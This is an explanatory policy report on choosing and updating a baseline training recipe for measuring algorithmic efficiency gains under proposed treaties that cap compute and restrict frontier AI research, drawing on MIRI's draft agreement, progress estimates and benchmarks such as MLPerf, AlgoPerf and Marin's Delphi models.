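# Choosing and updating the baseline training recipe for measuring AI research gains

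## Why a limit on AI research would need a baseline recipe

In machine learning, a baseline is the method that researchers compare a new method against. For a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the baseline is a whole training recipe, which includes everything another team would need to repeat the training run, from the network's design to the text it learns from. Anyone who reports that a new method halves the cost of training is comparing two recipes, so the size of the saving depends on both.

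Researchers normally pick their own baselines, but the choice could become a legal matter under some proposals to halt the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). Such proposals cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Some would also restrict research into training methods, because better methods get more capability from the same computing power. If the restriction depends on how much a method helps, someone has to decide what to compare it with.

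A detailed example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose staff argue that artificial superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, with the United States and China as its first members.

### How better methods weaken a compute cap

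The draft agreement measures training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 3×10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs need neither.

A second limit helps enforce the first by requiring any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. A group with a small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the banned scale in principle, but only slowly.

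Better methods would make this calculation out of date. The draft relies on an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, the two-year run on the same small cluster would take eight months after one year of progress, under three months after two, and about four weeks after three. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to cut the permitted cluster size by two-thirds every year. The draft says that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. It expresses uncertainty about whether anyone could monitor those computers, and the view that trying to do so would be wrong.

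*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments must lower the legal threshold for monitored clusters as methods improve, or dangerous models will fall below it. Lowering the threshold does not help with small clusters that nobody monitors. In Barnett's limiting case, someone can train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, and governing AI through compute would probably stop working.

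Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues point to the transformer, now the dominant network design in language modeling, which by one estimate cut the necessary operations by 7.2× on its own. Steady progress of 3× a year would at least give regulators warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, but a sudden jump might not.

The practical reason to restrict research separately is that much of the research behind these gains doesn't take much compute, so the compute cap does little to stop it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Barnett of the innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. About half of them took less than roughly 10^21 FLOP to develop, a tenth of the level at which the draft agreement starts to monitor training.

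### How fast methods improve

The 3× figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the result: the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 per year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3.

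Nobody observes this quantity directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of estimating it to the way economists estimate productivity growth. The paper writes capability as C = A·T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods, and attributes to A any growth in C that growth in T does not explain. Errors in the compute figures or the capability scores therefore also affect the estimate of A.

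Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, has since acknowledged its weaknesses. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter essay for the research group Epoch AI, he collected the published estimates and found that their error bars ran from about 1.1× to 300× a year. An estimate needs the training compute, release date and capability of many models, but data are scarce because developers often keep the compute secret and models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark.

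Estimates based on little data can be absurd. One common approach finds models that reached the same capability with less and less compute, and fits a trend line to them. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4, performed similarly and used around 5× less compute. If that pace held for a year, progress would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. Other researchers fit a statistical model to all the data, but the result then depends on the model's assumptions. The 2024 paper assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given moment, which Ho now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as 9× slower than estimated.

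Ho still believes that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, because quite different approaches agree on this. His best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. This estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. He suspects that a good part of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms.

Other recent estimates also vary. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. Its forecast for the following year is perhaps 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The same team used 3× in the draft agreement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months. At the low end, *On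 the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, estimates about 2.1× a year between 2012 and 2023, based on their own small experiments and published results.

The spread matters for a treaty. The draft agreement's ban starts at 100 times the compute at which monitoring starts. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, then a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 10^22 after ln 100 / ln r years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone.

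| Estimate | Yearly factor | Years until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 6.2 |
| Scher and colleagues, after Ho and colleagues | 3× | 4.2 |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | 6.3× | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10× | 2.0 |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | 20× | 1.5 |

These rates describe a field working at full speed with growing budgets. A ban would slow it, and Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would drop to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Even so, the case for some limit on research holds at every rate in the table. But the table can't help a regulator judge a particular proposal. A regulator reviewing a new optimizer needs to know what that optimizer does, and a yearly rate combines every change that every laboratory made.

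### What the drafts restrict

Article VIII of the draft agreement covers restricted research, including work on chip design and on methods for training across scattered sites, which an international technical body would either monitor or ban. Paragraph 1(a) covers better ways of training general-purpose AI if they would "significantly increase" what models can do, in the direction of superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" that developers need.

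This test depends only on the effect a method would have on capability or cost, so it could cover inventions that no drafter has foreseen. But the article gives no starting point for "reduce". It could be what the best public method needed on the day the agreement took effect, what the best method needs now, or what the developer in question was already spending. The article also gives no number for "dramatically". MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement repeats the wording without specifying either.

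Removing the adverbs does not solve the problem. Another version of the same article covers any change that would improve capabilities or efficiency, however slightly. A gain of 1% counts under that wording, and whether a change produces any gain at all can depend on the starting point.

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap also defines "algorithmic improvement" without naming a point of comparison. The definition covers any advance that leads either to "a reduction in the computational resources, data, time, or cost" of developing advanced AI, or to better capabilities. The treaty does not ban such advances, but it requires member states to review the compute threshold every year, partly because methods improve. A ban would need a point of comparison, though a yearly review hardly does.

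The compute thresholds in the MIRI draft already depend on a comparison of this sort. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained with less compute than that not to be dangerous "given current algorithms", meaning those of mid-2025. They do not specify which algorithms. That is probably good enough for a threshold with a wide safety margin, but it would not settle a dispute over whether a laboratory's experiment broke the law.

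The draft's Research Controls division could settle such disputes. Staffed by representatives of the member states, it would interpret and revise the boundaries of restricted research. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately for thirty days. An official baseline could therefore be added later as a technical rule, without changing the treaty text, but no one seems to have proposed one. Scher explicitly takes no position on which research an agreement should prohibit, and Barnett also leaves the exact scope to others. Scher notes that officials would have trouble reviewing research plans in advance because the effects of research are hard to predict. An agreed way to measure those effects could at least settle the matter once there are results.

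### The parts of a training recipe

A training run starts with a neural network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are close to random. The network reads text, predicts what comes next, and a program adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. To repeat a run, another team would need to know:

- the architecture, or the layout of the network, such as the transformer;
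- the tokenizer, which cuts text into the short pieces, called tokens, that the network reads;
- the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text;
- the hyperparameters, settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is), the batch size and the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters toward zero);
- the data, including the rules for filtering and mixing it;
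- the scaling rule, which fixes how the model, the data and the settings grow when the compute budget grows.

The draft agreement contains a similar list. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes architectures, optimizers, tokenizer methods, data curation, training algorithms, and ways of generating data and spreading the work over many chips. The definition covers post-training but not prompting, which does not change a model's parameters.

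The scaling rule is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the network itself. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published what is now called the Kaplan rule, after its first author, which put most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from the first rule to the second gave a 3.7× gain at 2023 compute levels. A baseline that fixed the architecture and optimizer but not the scaling rule would leave room for a gain of that size.

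### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of a method's worth is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match the baseline. A method that halves the compute has a gain of 2×. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare very different improvements on one scale.

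Gundlach and colleagues give a more general definition of the gain from replacing a baseline recipe A with a new recipe A′. The gain is a function f(C) such that training with A′ on C/f(C) FLOP matches the performance of training with A on C FLOP. The gain may change with the size of the run, so to get a single number, one has to pick a reference budget C₀ and report f(C₀).

Performance here often means validation loss, the model's average prediction error on text held out from training, where lower is better. A team trains the baseline at several compute budgets and plots its loss against compute. It then trains a model with the new method and uses the curve to find how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. The gain is that amount divided by the compute the new method used.

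Suppose the baseline reaches a certain loss with 10^20 FLOP and the new method reaches it with 8×10^19. Then C = 10^20 and C/f(C) = 8×10^19, so f(C) = 10^20 / (8×10^19) = 1.25. A gain of 1.25× means the new method uses 20% less compute, not 25% less.

No draft sets a numerical limit on this measure. As an illustration, an agreement could ban any method with a gain of 1.5× or more, a number invented for this example. A method with a gain of exactly 1.5× would need two thirds of the baseline's compute, or about 6.7×10^19 FLOP in the example above. The method described there needs more than that, so it would be legal. Real methods would fall on both sides of this limit. When Gundlach and colleagues tested common changes one at a time on small models, most contributed less than 1.5×, while a handful came close to 2× or passed it.

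The same method can show a different gain if the baseline changes. If the official recipe were an older one that needed 2×10^20 FLOP to reach the same loss, the gain would be 2.5× and the method would be illegal. If the baseline were a developer's private recipe that needed only 8.8×10^19 FLOP, the gain would be 1.1×. The new method's code and results are identical in all three cases. Gundlach and colleagues call measures that depend on the baseline in this way reference-dependent.

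Published estimates of the transformer's gain show a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues estimate a 7.2× gain over the mixture of other architectures in their data, with a 95% interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. They also cite an earlier comparison with a single translation model from 2014, in which the transformer needed 61× less compute. The two comparisons also use different tasks, so the gap is not all due to the baseline. Both figures are well above a 1.5× threshold, but for the many methods with gains between 1× and 2×, the choice of baseline could determine whether they exceed it.

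Davidson and colleagues faced the same choice on a small scale. Where they had several unimproved models, they compared against the best one, knowing that this gives a lower gain. That rule is sensible for a research paper, but a treaty that used it would need someone to decide which recipe is best, as of when, and whether secret recipes count.

### Four possible baselines

An agreement could freeze one public recipe on the day the agreement takes effect and measure every later method against that recipe. It could instead update the official recipe at regular intervals, so that each new method has to beat a more recent standard. It could also measure each developer's new method against the recipe that developer already uses. Or it could skip measurement and publish a list of approved techniques, as the MIRI draft does for training runs above 10^22 FLOP.

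No published proposal appears to name a baseline recipe for such a rule. The four positions are therefore reconstructed from draft treaties, papers on measurement and the way existing benchmarks handle their baselines. Apart from the approved list in the MIRI draft, they should not be taken as anyone's stated view.

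## Freezing one public recipe

With a frozen baseline, every later gain is a multiple of the same recipe's efficiency. A method with a 1.4× gain in the first year would still have a 1.4× gain in the tenth.

The main advantage of freezing one public recipe is that researchers would know the rule in advance. Under wording such as "dramatically reduce", they only find out whether a project is legal when an official decides. With a published recipe and a numerical limit, they could run a small comparison and stop if the result came close to the limit.

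With a frozen public recipe, anyone could run the same comparison, which matters in a treaty between governments that do not trust each other. A baseline run of 10^20 FLOP would take 16 H100s less than two hours. An inspector from either side could repeat a disputed run in an afternoon, on a cluster small enough to be exempt from the draft agreement's monitoring rules.

Results from different years would also be comparable. Suppose one laboratory measures a gain of 1.3× in 2027 and another measures 1.56× in 2030, against the same recipe and the same target loss. The later method is then 1.56 / 1.3 = 1.2 times as efficient as the earlier one. If the baseline had changed in between, someone would first have to measure the two baselines against each other, and any error in that measurement would carry over into the comparison. Finally, because the recipe is already public, no developer has to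 reveal a private one.

### Benchmarks that freeze a reference

Machine-learning benchmarks already work this way, at least for a few years at a time. The industry consortium MLCommons runs two of them: MLPerf Training, which compares computer systems, and AlgoPerf, which compares training algorithms.

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. In the stricter of its two divisions, every entrant must use the same model as an official reference implementation, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. MLCommons' developer guide, *Contributing*, requires the reference code to fix the versions of all software it depends on and to use 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. The code must also come with a list of the hyperparameters that entrants may change and their permitted values.

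An entrant could still gain an unfair advantage by changing the training so that the model needs less data to reach the target. MLCommons therefore has the reference trained many times beforehand, with at least three batch sizes and various random seeds, to record how much data it needs. Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction* describes a program that compares each entry with these records to find any that converge faster. If an entry used the same hyperparameters as the reference but needed fewer passes through the data, MLCommons adjusts its time to what the reference would have needed.

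A research regulator looking for algorithmic gains would have to check whether a run learned faster than a frozen reference. MLPerf's organizers need nearly the same check to remove such gains from their results.

The convergence records also show roughly how small a gain such a check could detect. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, MLCommons lists a standard deviation in the data needed to converge of 3% at a batch size of 16 and 7% at 128. Averaging ten runs, the usual number for an MLPerf entry, would reduce the uncertainty to about 1% and 2%. A limit of 1.5× is far outside that noise, but a rule against any improvement would be much harder to enforce because the noise could easily hide a real gain of 1%.

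AlgoPerf holds everything fixed except the training algorithm. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has nine workloads. Each workload consists of a data set, a model, a loss function, a target score and a time limit. The workloads include speech recognition, medical imaging and, new in this version, language modeling. Every run uses four Nvidia A100 chips. Entrants supply code for five functions, such as the one that updates the parameters, and cannot alter the model. The batch size is the only setting they may choose separately for each workload.

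There are two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, an entrant supplies a range of settings and the organizers try several of them on each workload. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the first competition, in which the organizers ran five trials in each of five separate studies. The score was the median of the five studies' best times. Under self-tuning, the entrant gets one configuration for all workloads, and any search during training counts toward the algorithm's time. Self-tuning entries now have 1.5 times the time limit of external-tuning entries, down from three times in the first competition.

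Neither benchmark has stayed frozen for long. The first AlgoPerf competition used eight workloads and eight older V100 chips, so its times are not directly comparable with the new ones. Measuring gains in FLOP would avoid this problem, because the count doesn't depend on the chip. MLPerf last used its GPT-3 benchmark in version 4.1. In June, MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026) announced the results of version 6.0, which added two new benchmarks. Data sets and starting checkpoints need to remain available for only a year after a benchmark's last use, while a treaty might have to preserve them for decades.

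### What a regulator would have to write down

Delphi, a family of language models that the open-development project Marin released in 2026, provides a good template for the written specification. Marin's information page for one of these models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, lists nearly everything a baseline would need.

| Item | Entry for this Delphi model |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer in the style of Alibaba's Qwen 3, with 33 layers and a width of 3,328 |
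| Tokenizer | Llama 3's, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens |
| Optimizer | AdamH, a version of the common optimizer Adam that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant |
| Learning-rate schedule | Linear rise over the first 10% of the run, linear fall to zero over the last 20% |
| Data and parameters | 6.96 billion tokens, 6.70 billion parameters |
| Numerical precision | Parameters stored in 32 bits, calculations in 16 bits |
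| Data mixture | Nemotron-CC, StarCoderData and ProofPile 2, all public |
| Training compute | 3×10^20 FLOP |

Some of these entries need more than a single value. The data ratio here is about 1 token per parameter because Delphi includes models of various sizes at each compute budget to find the best size. The largest Delphi run had 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, or 24 tokens per parameter. The specification would therefore have to give the scaling rule that sets the ratio at each budget.

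Batch size also affects how much compute a recipe needs. In the MLPerf records for the Llama 3.1 model, raising the batch size from 16 to 128 increased the data needed to reach the target from about 162,000 training samples to 346,000. With the rest of the recipe unchanged, the larger batch needed 2.1 times as much compute.

A new tokenizer can change the validation loss without making the model better or worse, because the loss is usually averaged per token and longer tokens are harder to predict. Measuring the loss per byte of text avoids this, provided the specification requires it for both recipes.

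Compute-equivalent gain, when measured in FLOP, misses savings from lower numerical precision. If a new method allows training in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic, the number of operations can stay the same while a suitable chip performs each one faster. Training then costs less, but the measured gain is 1×. A regulator who wanted to restrict such methods would have to count them separately.

The specification also needs to name an exact version of the code. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, the winning algorithm reached its targets on a different set of workloads when written in PyTorch than when written in JAX, another programming framework. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute this to differences in running speed, which would matter less for a measure in FLOP. But they also describe a mistake in an earlier version of the algorithm, which collected certain statistics from one set of parameters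 and then used them with another. Correcting it made a failing image-recognition run stable. Recipes in active use keep changing. The Allen Institute for AI describes its training library, *OLMo-core*, as "under rapid development". A regulator would have to name one release and decide in advance whether to correct any mistakes found in it later.

Even the FLOP total depends on a convention. A common shortcut multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens by 6. For the Delphi model in the table, this gives 2.8×10^20 FLOP if all parameters count, and 2.4×10^20 without the input and output tables that translate between tokens and the network's internal numbers. Marin's figure of 3×10^20 matches a fuller count, which leaves out only the input table but adds the arithmetic for comparing each token with the others in the text. The highest of these totals is 1.23 times the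 lowest, for the same run. Most of the difference cancels out when the baseline and the new method share an architecture, but not if the new method changes the vocabulary or the length of text the model reads at once.

Another choice is whether to count the optimizer's own arithmetic. Muon, a 2024 optimizer that adjusts whole matrices of parameters rather than each number separately, does extra work at every step. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) mostly ignores this work and compares token counts, because good implementations keep the extra work below 10%. That is reasonable for a research paper, but a method close to a legal limit could pass or fail depending on whether the extra work is counted.

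### Frozen settings or a frozen tuning procedure

A regulator could freeze either the hyperparameters or a procedure for finding them. Fixed values are simpler, since two inspectors who enter the same numbers should get nearly the same result, but good values for one training run can be poor ones for another.

Kasimbeg and colleagues measured how much speed is lost by using one configuration for every workload instead of tuning for each. They tried 100 configurations for each of four optimizers on all nine AlgoPerf workloads, then compared the best single configuration with the best one for each workload. With a single configuration, NAdamW, a close relative of the standard optimizer AdamW, kept 65.5% of its speed score, and Muon kept 47.0%. Choosing settings separately for each workload therefore made NAdamW about 1.5 times as fast and Muon about 2.1 times as fast. If a baseline used one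 fixed configuration everywhere and a new method had its settings chosen for each test, tuning alone could produce a gain of 1.5×. These workloads range from advertising clicks to molecules, so a recipe used only for language models would probably lose less.

A fixed step count can even keep a method from having much effect. The runner-up among the 2026 self-tuning entries used AdEMAMix, an optimizer that gradually introduces a long-term memory of earlier adjustments. The entry was set to introduce this memory over 500,000 steps, but the AlgoPerf runs lasted roughly 8,000 to 113,000 steps. As a result, the optimizer hardly used the memory, and the entry behaved like well-tuned AdamW. Delphi avoids this kind of error in its learning-rate schedule by setting the rise and fall as percentages of the run.

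Delphi also replaces some fixed settings with formulas. One multiplies the learning rate by (2.5 billion / T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens. For the 600-billion-token run, this correction alone reduces the learning rate to about 19% of its reference value. The formula can be frozen as easily as a number, and it covers runs of every length, though it may not stay accurate far outside the range Marin tested.

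The alternative is to freeze the search procedure, which would specify in writing which settings to vary, over what range, how many runs to allow and how to choose the winner. Wen and colleagues provide a detailed example. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept the best value, and repeated the cycle until nothing improved. They did this in six experimental setups with models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters. They then retuned the hyperparameters whose best values changed with scale, and fitted formulas to predict the best values for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

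A search of this kind takes more compute. Scoring one external-tuning entry in the first AlgoPerf competition took Kasimbeg and colleagues about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight V100s, compared with 1,847 hours for a self-tuning entry. For a language-model test at 10^20 FLOP per run, AlgoPerf's scheme of 25 runs would take 2.5×10^21 FLOP, or just under two days on 16 H100s. That is practical for a disputed method but slow to repeat for every idea a laboratory tries.

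*Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) offers a compromise by selecting short lists of NAdamW settings that perform well across the AlgoPerf workloads. An inspector would try each entry on the list and keep the best result. This keeps the number of runs small and known in advance, without making the baseline depend on a single guess.

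For a regulator, the tuning procedure matters most for the new method. Benchmark entrants have good reason to tune their own methods well because they want to show a large gain, but a developer facing a ban at 1.5× would want to show a small one and could do so by choosing a poor learning rate. Publishing the baseline's settings would not prevent this. The inspectors would have to tune the new method themselves, using a procedure the developer can't influence. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page for AlgoPerf describes a similar arrangement, in which the organizers compute all results. A workable rule would probably freeze both the baseline, as a set of formulas, and the tuning procedure for everything compared with it.

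### Candidate recipes

Few training recipes can serve as the baseline, because it has to be fully open. Many developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but withhold the training data or parts of the method.

Ai2's OLMo 2 and its successor, Olmo 3, meet that requirement. The Interconnects newsletter article *Olmo 3* lists the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints, logs and a technical report among the materials released with them. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the successor's 32-billion-parameter base model outperformed Marin's 32B model and the larger Apertus 70B, and came within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and code. Olmo 3 base models come in only two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, but an inspector with 16 H100s would need settings for much smaller models.

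Marin published comparable details about its own 8B and 32B models, but it changed their recipes during training. According to its retrospective, Marin began the 8B run without fully knowing the best recipe and revised the one it was using as evidence came in. The 32B run was unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, after which Marin had to change the method again. The records are detailed enough to retrace those runs, but they don't specify what an inspector should do at a different size.

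The setup Wen and colleagues used to compare optimizers is better suited to small tests. They ran it in Marin's code, with a Llama 2 architecture and AdamW as the baseline. They trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 1 to 8 times the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla rule recommends. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the runs range from about 2×10^18 to 1.4×10^21 FLOP. They published the best settings they found, along with their code and logs.

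| Recipe | Sizes with published settings | Strength | Main weakness as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | Best fully open 32B base model in Ai2's comparison | Hard to rerun at small scale |
| Marin 32B | One run, scaled up from 8B | Well behind Olmo 3 in mathematics and code | Recipe changed during the run |
| Llama-style AdamW | 0.13B to 1.2B | Carefully tuned, but newer optimizers are 1.1× to 1.4× as efficient | No large models |
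| Delphi | 3×10^18 to 10^23 FLOP | Newer optimizer and scaling rule | Not designed to produce the strongest finished model |

Delphi looks like the best fit. Its largest run is a tenth of the draft agreement's ban level, and its smallest would take a few minutes on 16 H100s. Before the largest run, the Marin team published a forecast of its final loss that proved accurate to within 0.2%. The forecast was based on smaller Delphi models that together used 300 times less compute. A regulator could use the same method to estimate the baseline's performance at sizes too large to rerun for every case.

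It is hard to judge from published scores which recipe is currently strongest. The comparison between Olmo 3 and Marin 32B is between finished models, which used different data and did not all receive the same amount of training. A weaker recipe can produce a better model if it gets more training. Before choosing a baseline, a regulator would want to train the candidates with equal compute, ideally at several sizes.

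### A dense or a mixture-of-experts reference

All the recipes in the table produce dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent large models use a mixture of experts instead. In these models, parts of the network consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

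A dense reference meant to represent current practice is out of date before the agreement begins. For this reason, MLCommons added a benchmark in 2026 based on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent open-weight mixture-of-experts model that also uses Muon in place of AdamW. Open projects are moving the same way. In October 2026, for example, Ai2 released a new version of its training software for large mixture-of-experts models. Against a dense AdamW baseline, the mixture-of-experts design and Muon would both count as gains, although both had long been public.

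But a mixture-of-experts reference is harder to specify and rerun. Early in training, the model tends to send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. In the new MLPerf benchmark, MLCommons (2026) found that this imbalance lasted for about half the measured time. The organizers therefore start from parameters that DeepSeek had already trained. Because they had replaced DeepSeek's tokenizer with Llama's, they also had to train those parameters for another 50 steps to restore the balance. This works for timing hardware, but the regulator needs a research baseline to measure how quickly a recipe learns from the beginning, and starting from a trained model would skip part of that learning.

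The benchmark also spreads each layer's experts over 64 chips, four times as many as the draft agreement allows outside a monitored facility. Smaller models would need fewer chips. In May 2026, the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang reported on a Marin run with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gave the forecast loss as 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower. So a fully open project can now predict this type of training fairly well, although one large run covers much less than Delphi's full range of sizes.

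A dense recipe is therefore the more practical main reference, since more people can check it. But dense models have no experts, so a dense reference alone can't be used to measure gains from better ways of balancing experts. A second frozen recipe for mixture-of-experts models would cover that research, but would also require a rule about which reference applies to which method.

### The problem of ageing

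The main objection to any frozen recipe is that the field improves while the recipe stays the same. Suppose researchers publish five improvements after the freeze, each with a gain of 1.1×. Each is legal under a limit of 1.5×. If the gains multiply, a university that combines all five gets a gain of 1.1^5, or about 1.6×, which puts it over the limit even though it hasn't discovered anything.

Private recipes could be over the limit from the first day. In September 2026, the AI company Magic announced a recipe more than 10 times as compute-efficient as those of leading open-weight base models. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Any experiment that Magic ran on top of its usual recipe would show a gain far above 1.5× over a typical open recipe, even if the experiment itself improved nothing.

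One remedy is to test each new method by adding it alone to the frozen recipe. The measured gain then no longer includes other public improvements, so the university in the example would comply with the law. But a developer could also combine many small private improvements without exceeding the limit. And some methods only work together with other recent changes, so they would look useless in an old recipe.

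Defenders of a frozen recipe could reply that safety depends on the total efficiency gain, because better methods weaken the compute thresholds whether they come from one secret discovery or twenty public papers. A fixed baseline measures that total directly. If the best available recipe becomes four times as efficient as the frozen one, the regulator knows to cut the thresholds to a quarter.

This is a good answer for setting compute thresholds, but it doesn't help the university. To help the university, the regulator could keep a public record of the largest gain from published methods and divide a laboratory's measured gain by it. If published methods have reached 1.6× and a laboratory's new recipe reaches 2×, the laboratory's own contribution is 2 / 1.6 = 1.25×. The division is valid as long as both measurements use the same target loss. However, someone would have to keep the record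 current, which brings back part of the work of updating the baseline.

Using the frozen recipe would also take more compute as methods improve. To measure a new method with a total gain of 10× in a run of 10^20 FLOP, an inspector needs to know how the baseline performs at 10^21 FLOP. With a total gain of 100×, the baseline run reaches 10^22 FLOP, where the draft agreement's monitoring begins. Forecasts like Delphi's would postpone this problem. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3%, for example, an error of 0.2% in the forecast loss changes the estimated gain by about 5%. Marin has tested its forecast across a 300-fold range of compute. At the draft's assumed rate of 3× a year, total gains would reach 300× in a little over five years, though progress under a ban should be slower.

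## Updating the baseline as known methods improve

Re-baselining means replacing the official baseline with a newer recipe as public methods improve. The argument for it is that an agreement restricts research to prevent new discoveries, and a laboratory that uses a published method hasn't discovered anything. But ordinary practice can look like a breakthrough when it is measured against an old baseline.

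*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) hosts the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train small language models to a target loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. One of its two tracks uses models with about 350 million parameters. The first recipe on this track took 5.8 hours to reach the target loss. The second, in January 2025, took 29.3 minutes, about 12 times as fast. Its author had scaled up the recipe from the other track, for models about a third of the size, where the improvements were already public. This speedup would have far exceeded a limit of 1.5× over the first recipe.

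The track for smaller models has a longer history, with 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026 that together made training 31 times as fast. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, classified these records by the source of their techniques. Techniques that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by 3.0, and ideas invented in the competition by 1.6. The split is rough because it relies on one researcher's judgment, with help from an AI model. But someone who only copied existing techniques would still have far exceeded a 1.5× limit.

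An old baseline also makes the whole field seem faster than it is. The speedrun's 31× gain in 22 months is about 6.5× a year, but its first recipe replicated GPT-2, a model from 2019. Gundlach's essay *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* treats the speedrun as a record of progress since GPT-2 and estimates a gain of about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026.

### The arithmetic of fixed and moving baselines

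Suppose five research groups each publish an improvement that builds on the previous one and adds a gain of 1.2×. If the gains multiply, the total is 1.2^5, or about 2.49×. In practice, gains often combine to less than their product. The table applies the illustrative limit of 1.5× to this sequence.

| Project | Gain over the frozen baseline | Gain over a baseline updated after each step | Most that the next project could add under the frozen baseline |
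|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20× | 1.2× | 1.25× |
| 2 | 1.44× | 1.2× | 1.04× |
| 3 | 1.73× (over the limit) | 1.2× | Nothing |
| 4 | 2.07× (over the limit) | 1.2× | Nothing |
| 5 | 2.49× (over the limit) | 1.2× | Nothing |

Measured against the frozen baseline, the third project breaks the law even though it contributes no more than the first. In general, if the limit is L and public methods have already reached a total gain of P, the next project can add at most a factor of L/P, which shrinks with each published improvement.

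All five projects are allowed against the updated baseline, and so is every later project of the same size. Total progress after n updates can approach L^n, which has no upper bound as n grows. Freezing the recipe would instead tighten the limit on each later project.

Updating the baseline more often loosens the limit more. If the regulator measures complete recipes and allows a gain of just under 1.5× each time, total progress can reach the rates below. The last column shows how long the gap between the draft agreement's monitoring and ban thresholds would last.

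| Interval between updates | Fastest legal progress per year | Years until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 1.08× | 57 |
| One year | 1.5× | 11.4 |
| Six months | 2.25× | 5.7 |
| Three months | 5.1× | 2.8 |

The draft agreement assumes that, without restrictions, methods would improve 3× a year. At that rate, the best recipe gains 1.5× about every 4.4 months. If the regulator updated the baseline more often than that, the limit would only stop large jumps and wouldn't slow a field that advanced in small steps.

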